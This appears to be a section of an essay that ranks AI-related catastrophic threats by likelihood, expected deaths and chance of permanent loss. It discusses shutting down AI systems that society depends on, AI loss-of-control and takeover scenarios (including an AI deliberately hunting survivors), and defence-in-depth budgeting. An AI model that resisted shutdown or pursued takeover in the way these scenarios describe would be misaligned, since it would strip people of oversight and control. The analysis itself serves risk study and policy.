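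Errors in the 26% don't affect the 63% and 35%, because they cancel out in the division. Those two figures depend on the authors' guesses about how often people would recover in different circumstances. For catastrophes without loss of control, the authors kept the chance of no recovery between 20% and 55%, because they thought people in charge of an AI system would probably limit the damage. For loss of control, they went as high as 80%. The gap between the 63% and the 35% therefore comes largely from their assumptions. They used single numbers with no ranges, and one of them later conceded that they should have spoken to at least a few researchers.

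"Unrecoverable" also has an unusual meaning in the essay, where it includes a worldwide dystopia with less than a 50% chance of returning to its earlier level within 1,000 years. A society with a 40% chance would count, as would one that was sure to recover but would take 3,000 years. The essay also argues that killing 95% of people would be enough to cause a collapse, because survivors could not reach the remaining fossil fuels, though MacAskill is much more optimistic.

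The table also does not compare causes that remain with causes that end, because the essay puts permanent dictatorship and the lock-in of poor values under "other causes", together with pandemics and nuclear war. Moving dictatorship and lock-in to the first column could change both percentages. The 26% comes from forecasts of mass death, so it leaves out a takeover in which nearly everyone lives. The essay is useful mainly as an early example of asking about recovery separately, and its numbers should not go into a new estimate.

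### Switching off a system that people need

People might be unable to remove the cause of a disaster because they depend on it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a company can have the legal right and technical means to shut an AI system down and still be reluctant, because it has no other way to keep essential services running. If AI schedules a country's power stations, routes its food deliveries and runs its hospital records, switching it off could cause some of the harm the shutdown is meant to prevent.

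A shutdown is worth its cost if

p × L > S

where p is the chance that the system is about to cause a disaster, L is the harm that a shutdown would prevent, and S is the harm that the shutdown itself would do. Suppose that L is $5 trillion and S is $50 billion. Officials should act once p passes 1%. If the country comes to rely on the system so heavily that S rises to $500 billion, they should wait until p passes 10%. The same warning that justified a shutdown one year would no longer justify it a few years later, although the system had become no safer. Officials who could not put a price on a permanent loss of control would not be able to calculate L at all, but they would still feel the pressure from S.

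Switching off one AI system may not be enough to stop the disaster. Other copies may be running in different companies and countries, and people or other software may already have acted on their outputs. Extra copies keep services going when one fails, but they also make a dangerous process harder to stop.

Recovery plans may also rely on the infrastructure they are supposed to replace, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn. Most power stations, for example, need electricity to start, which is why Portugal relied on two that don't. An organization whose engineers use an AI model to diagnose faults and write repairs would need a similar backup in case that model caused the fault. It could use another company's model, if that one didn't have the same weakness, or rely on staff who still knew how to do the work by hand.

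The skills needed to work without AI fade without practice, and a written plan doesn't show whether anyone still has them. A hospital or grid operator could find out by running for a day without its AI systems, while it can still switch them back on.

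## How severity assumptions change which AI threats come first

A government that pays for drills for operating without AI has less to spend on vaccines or spare grid transformers. Which threat it prepares for first depends on what it counts when it compares threats.

### Three threats in three orders

In this example, the first three columns of figures are invented and the last two come from multiplying them:

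| Threat | Chance in the next ten years | Average deaths if it happens | Chance of no recovery if it happens | Expected deaths | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure outage | 10% | 10,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 1% | 100 million | 1% | 1 million | 0.01% |
| Loss of control | 0.5% | 10 million | 60% | 50,000 | 0.3% |

The outage is the most likely, the pandemic has the most expected deaths, and loss of control has the highest chance of permanent loss. The 60% figure for loss of control is high because an AI system, or the people who own it, might still be there to stop everyone else from recovering. The experts' severity ratings described earlier would not help a government choose between these rankings, because their top grade covers both recoverable and permanent harm.

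The pandemic would rank above loss of control on the last measure only if the chance of never recovering from it exceeded 30%. That seems far too high for a disaster that kills 100 million people, just over 1% of humanity. The 1918 influenza killed a larger share, and the world recovered. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez expects that even after a much worse collapse, survivors would need a couple of thousand years at most to regain today's technology. People lived as hunter-gatherers for far longer than that without dying out, so survivors would probably have enough time to recover.

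The inputs also constrain one another. If 30% of these pandemics ended in extinction, the average death toll would be at least 2.4 billion, not 100 million. An average of 10 million deaths from loss of control allows extinction in at most one case in 800, so nearly all the permanent losses in that row must be takeovers that most people survive. Someone who thinks that one loss of control in 20 would end in extinction would need to enter at least 400 million deaths. Entering 400 million gives 2 million expected deaths, which puts loss of control ahead of the pandemic on that measure too. Expected deaths from the two threats are equal if about one loss of control in 40 ends in extinction.

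The priority given to nuclear war also depends on how much weight permanent loss receives. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites Toby Ord's estimates that the next 100 years carry about a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war, but only about a 0.1% chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Ord puts the chance of a permanent loss from an engineered pandemic at 3%. A government that wanted to save lives soon would give nuclear war a high priority, while one that cared only about permanent loss would move some of its funding for preventing nuclear war to pandemics and AI.

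### How much worse is a permanent loss?

Choosing between the orders requires a moral judgment about how much worse a catastrophe is if it is permanent. The best-known argument is in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to the profile *Derek Parfit*, he believed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought it was between the two wars. With today's population, the 99% war would kill 7.9 billion people, and extinction would add only 80 million deaths. But survivors of the 99% war might rebuild, and humanity could then last for a very long time. According to Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, Parfit concluded that destroying mankind would be "much worse than most people think".

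Whether people judge extinction to be uniquely bad depends on what they are asked to consider. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged it uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when respondents were prompted to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

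Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, draw a strong conclusion from Parfit's comparison. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argues that on many theories of value, even a fairly small cut in existential risk has enormous expected value. Under his "maxipok" rule, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome" (any outcome without an existential catastrophe), only the last column of the table matters.

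One can also give permanence a finite weight and add the two measures together:

total harm = expected deaths + P(permanent loss) × W

W is the number of deaths that would be as bad as the permanence alone, in addition to the deaths already counted. With the invented figures, loss of control comes first if W is more than about 330 million, or 4% of the 8 billion people now alive. Someone who doesn't care about future generations could still accept a W that high if they thought that, for each person now alive, living under a permanent takeover would be more than 4% as bad as dying.

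The weight W matters more if loss of control is less likely. If the probability were a tenth of the one assumed, W would have to exceed 5 billion for loss of control to rank first. Many people would hesitate to give that much weight to a takeover that left nearly everyone alive.

### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, questions whether reducing existential risk has astronomical value, even for people who agree with Parfit. The argument starts from a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and brings the same chance of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

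v(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose every century carries the same risk r and is worth v if humanity survives it. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, and does nothing about later risks, raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving is worth v / r, which includes this century and the expected value of later ones. The action is therefore worth f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk, and removing this century's risk completely is worth only v, the value of one century. A higher risk makes the action more urgent but also makes humanity less likely to last long enough to benefit.

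Reducing risk can be worth much more if each century is better than the last. If value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 centuries when the risk is 20% per century, and about 50,000 when it is 0.2%. The cut is therefore worth less by the estimates of people who think the risk is high, who are also the people most worried about it.

Their best answer is that the danger is temporary. Thorstad calculates the value of the same 10% cut if the risk is 20% a century for a while and then falls:

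| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Cutting present risk is very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad sees little reason to expect both. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future more dangerous. Greater wisdom or wealth might help, but Thorstad doubts that either would reduce the risk enough.

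Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under a single entity that manages the other risks. This omission matters a great deal for AI threats. Control by such an entity might also be the permanent loss that people were trying to avoid.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that even a small chance of lasting safety gives the future a very large expected value. The table partly supports this. If there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries, the 10% cut is worth about 1.7v on average, compared with 0.1v if the risk never falls. Nearly all of the 1.7v comes from the 1% chance.

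Thorstad's model would not change which of the three threats comes first by chance of permanent loss, because it lowers the value of the future equally for all of them. It also leaves the future valuable enough to put loss of control first in the combined calculation. If the risk is 20% a century, surviving this century is worth five centuries. With 8 billion people alive throughout, that is 4 trillion years of life, compared with 13 billion years lost if 330 million people each die 40 years early. The argument has more force against the claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more important than, say, relieving poverty.

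### Very small chances and partial losses

Expected values can also lead to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else. If the future could hold 10 quadrillion lives, a precaution that cut the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth 10,000 lives in expectation. A government could then justify funding almost any precaution instead of hospitals, and nobody could check whether the precaution had made a difference.

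One solution is to put an upper limit on how good a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, explains that with such a limit, any sacrifice becomes unjustified if the chance of success is small enough, however good the outcome. It also describes a peaceful future in which a hundred billion people live happy lives. Giving up that future for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better would go against common sense.

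The objection hardly applies to the 0.3% chance that loss of control causes permanent loss, because governments regulate cars to reduce smaller risks. It applies more strongly to a single research grant that might lower that chance by a billionth.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a different reason not to rank threats by the chance of an existential catastrophe, which is that many permanent losses are partial. In its example, governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the chance of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and make every later period 5% worse. Under Maxipok, they should form it, even though this loses about 5% of the future's value to save 1%.

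The same problem could affect the example. Suppose there were a 20% chance that early decisions about AI would lock in slightly worse institutions and permanently reduce the future's value by 5%. The expected loss would be 1% of that value, more than three times the maximum expected loss from loss of control. The table has no row for this threat, and a list limited to drastic losses would leave it out.

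### The case from present lives alone

Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war gives a risk of about 17% over the next 100 years, or 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

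They propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, including vaccine development, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. The benefits follow in four steps:

1. The measures cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
2. That saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
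4. Discounting that at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit goes to people who are already alive, so the measures would pass the test even if only those people were counted. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

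The weakest input is the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, which the authors defend as a low bar but do not derive. The measures would break even at a cut of about 0.06 points, or roughly a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe in the coming decade. Ord's 10% figure for AI covers existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes where people survive but humanity permanently loses its potential, so treating all of it as at least 5 billion deaths probably overstates the lives at stake.

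Justifying pandemic spending takes less of this guesswork. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so this calculation can use a rough historical rate.

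Of the roughly $320 billion in itemized costs, about $300 billion would go to biological threats and up to $10 billion to AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk. The highest-priority threat does not necessarily need the largest budget, since AI research may cost much less than monitoring a whole country's wastewater for pathogens.

Shulman and Thornley expect a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, because many of the best measures protect both people alive now and future generations. The main exception is refuges, which would shelter a small group who could rebuild after a catastrophe. Refuges would save few of the people now alive, so an ordinary analysis gives them little value. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year out of concern for future generations, that would raise $1.65 billion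 a year for refuges.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Once a government has chosen a threat, it has to decide at which stage to stop it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defense. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Extinction requires all three to fail:

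p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and e is the chance of extinction if it becomes global. The formula also works for other permanent losses if e is the chance of no recovery. The figures in the first example could break down like this, with a national or regional disaster standing in for a global one in the case of the outage (the split between the first two columns is invented too):

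| Threat | Prevention fails | Response fails | Resilience fails | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure outage | 50% | 20% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Loss of control | 5% | 10% | 60% | 0.3% |

Because the three chances multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times a budget could halve each chance, rather than how many percentage points it could remove. A chance close to 100% is often hard to halve. For example, little can stop the damage from becoming global once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids before they hit and securing food for afterwards.

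If the budget is large, strengthening all three layers usually reduces the risk most. Suppose the first halving in each layer costs $1 billion, and each further halving costs twice as much as the one before. With $7 billion, a government could cut the risk to 1/8 by halving one layer three times, or to 1/32 by halving two layers twice and the third once. With only $1 billion, it could halve just one layer.

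Outages are already so unlikely to cause permanent loss that saving lives and limiting lost output are better reasons to spend money on preparing for them. Backup batteries and spare transformers would probably do more good than shelters for rebuilding civilization. Food reserves and hand tools would help if an outage lasted for months.

Pandemics justify spending on every layer of defence. Limits on access to dangerous materials could stop a release, and early detection is especially valuable because infections can grow exponentially. If both failed, isolated and self-sufficient communities could still escape infection. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note a counterargument that extra shelters would add little, because remote peoples and submarine crews already provide some of this protection.

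Loss of control is different because an AI system might deliberately look for survivors and anticipate their plans. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this "agency risk", and it is a reason to prioritize spending on prevention and early response.

Resilience against loss of control could still be worth funding even if it barely improves the chance of recovery. Suppose a program of shelters and independent equipment cuts the chance of never recovering from the pandemic from 1% to 0.5%, but cuts the figure for loss of control only from 60% to 59%. Each change lowers the overall chance of permanent loss by 0.005 percentage points. The one-point cut for loss of control matters as much as the halving for the pandemic because loss of control is much more likely to be permanent.

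The layers can also interfere with one another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, might slow research on a treatment. Success in one layer also reduces the benefit of the next measure. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a 1% risk from engineered pathogens that safer research and better detection would each halve. Either one alone removes 0.5 percentage points, and adding the other removes another 0.25.

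### Resilient foods or AI safety?

The next dollar can do more good against a smaller threat if other people are already spending on the largest one. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares research on AI safety with preparations to produce food after a disaster that blocks sunlight or damages harvests, based on how much of humanity's long-term value each dollar would save.

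The model has two versions, one based partly on a survey of researchers and one on Sandberg's own estimates. Each was run many times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. In the survey version, the average chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia is about 0.6% a year. On average, such a war would destroy 42% of humanity's long-term value, and food preparations would prevent 30% of that loss and stay useful for 20 years. Multiplying these averages suggests that spending about $100 million on the preparations would save 1.5% of humanity's long-term value. The model also includes smaller food shortages.

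For AI, the model assumes that about 500 safety researchers will be working by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their total work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes. Each new researcher costs $6 million over a career and raises the eventual total by 2.3 people, including that researcher.

| Comparison with a further dollar for AI safety | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
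|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first dollar for food does more good | 98% | 99% |
| Chance that the 100-millionth dollar for food does more good | 84% | 93% |

Denkenberger and colleagues had to make the three to five most important inputs pessimistic at the same time to reverse the result. But they say the difficulty of predicting civilization's long-run path greatly reduces their overall confidence. The survey is also weak evidence. Only 8 of 32 researchers replied, including two of the paper's authors, and four of the eight had ties to ALLFED, which promotes resilient foods.

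Much of the result comes from how little had already been spent on these foods. People had spent less than $1 million directly on preparing them, while the model assumes that AI safety had already received $3 billion. It also assumes that each further dollar is worth less in proportion to the total already spent. Denkenberger and colleagues accept that AI is the more important threat, but they are comparing how much good a little extra money would do in each field.

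The percentages are now dated. The paper cites GPT-3 as an example of AI becoming more general and puts spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year. It also acknowledges that advanced AI would cut short the benefit of the food preparations, either by causing a catastrophe or by providing better ways to survive one. If the preparations stayed useful for five years instead of 20, they would be worth about a quarter as much.

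In *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) also found a 50% to 88% chance that spending $40 million on planning for a loss of industry in a worldwide outage would do more good per dollar than AI safety research. In a post about the study, Denkenberger and colleagues add that AI safety should still get more money in total.

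### If the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten

Severity may seem too uncertain to rank anything. But a ranking needs only the order to be right, and a large gap between two threats can survive a large error. This table shows what would happen to the leaders in the first example if one input, or two, were wrong by a factor of ten in the least favorable direction:

| Measure | Leader | Lead over the runner-up | One error | Two errors |
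|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Outage | 10 times | Could tie | Could lose |
| Expected deaths | Pandemic | 20 times | Stays first | Could lose |
| Chance of permanent loss | Loss of control | 30 times | Stays first | Could lose |

The lower rankings are equally secure on the last two measures, where the gaps are 50-fold and 100-fold, but much less secure on probability, because the pandemic is only twice as likely as loss of control.

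Errors in two inputs can compound, but they can also cancel out. Suppose each input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth, and the errors are independent and lognormal. The pandemic would then still rank above loss of control in expected deaths about 86% of the time, and loss of control would still rank above the pandemic in the chance of permanent loss about 88% of the time.

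Some of these inputs are uncertain by more than a factor of ten. In Denkenberger and colleagues' paper, the survey's average estimate was that a 10% fall in the world's food supply would destroy 13% of humanity's long-term value. Sandberg's estimate was 0.03%, which is smaller by a factor of more than 400. The average death toll from a pandemic is also hard to estimate, because rare, enormous pandemics account for so much of it.

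The pandemic's lead in expected deaths is the more fragile of the two, since it disappears if more than about one in 40 losses of control ends in extinction. Some researchers would put that chance much higher. By contrast, the outage would overtake loss of control on the last measure only if its chance of no recovery exceeded 3%, which is 3,000 times the figure in the example. A government could reasonably act on that gap while admitting that it doesn't know either number well.

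### When one disaster changes the odds of another

The tests so far change one input at a time, but real threats affect each other. In the example, an outage causes only 1,000 expected deaths. Suppose it also disrupted laboratories and hospitals so badly that the chance of a pandemic rose from 1% to 3%. That would add 200,000 expected deaths. If the outage instead frightened governments into precautions that cut the chance of a pandemic to 0.5%, it would prevent 50,000 expected deaths. Either indirect effect would be much larger than the 1,000 expected deaths the outage causes directly.

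Smaller disasters have helped cause larger ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to the airport where they collided, and the congestion kept planes from taxiing on separate routes. A global catastrophe could similarly weaken the defenses against the next one.

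Disasters do not always prompt much precaution. Shulman and Thornley report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and that funding to prevent pandemics did not rise much after COVID-19. One law added about $2 billion, while Congress dropped another $2.7 billion from a larger bill. A government therefore may not be able to count on a minor AI disaster to make people careful.

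Precautions can also make a disaster more likely by making it less frightening. Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies of nuclear winter were one reason the Soviet Union reduced its arsenal, so a plan to feed survivors might weaken the motive for disarmament. Denkenberger and colleagues allowed for this by lowering the benefit of their food preparations by an average of 4% in the survey version and 0.4% in Sandberg's. They based these reductions on the size of Cold War arsenals, but a company deciding how carefully to release an AI system might react differently to a backup plan.
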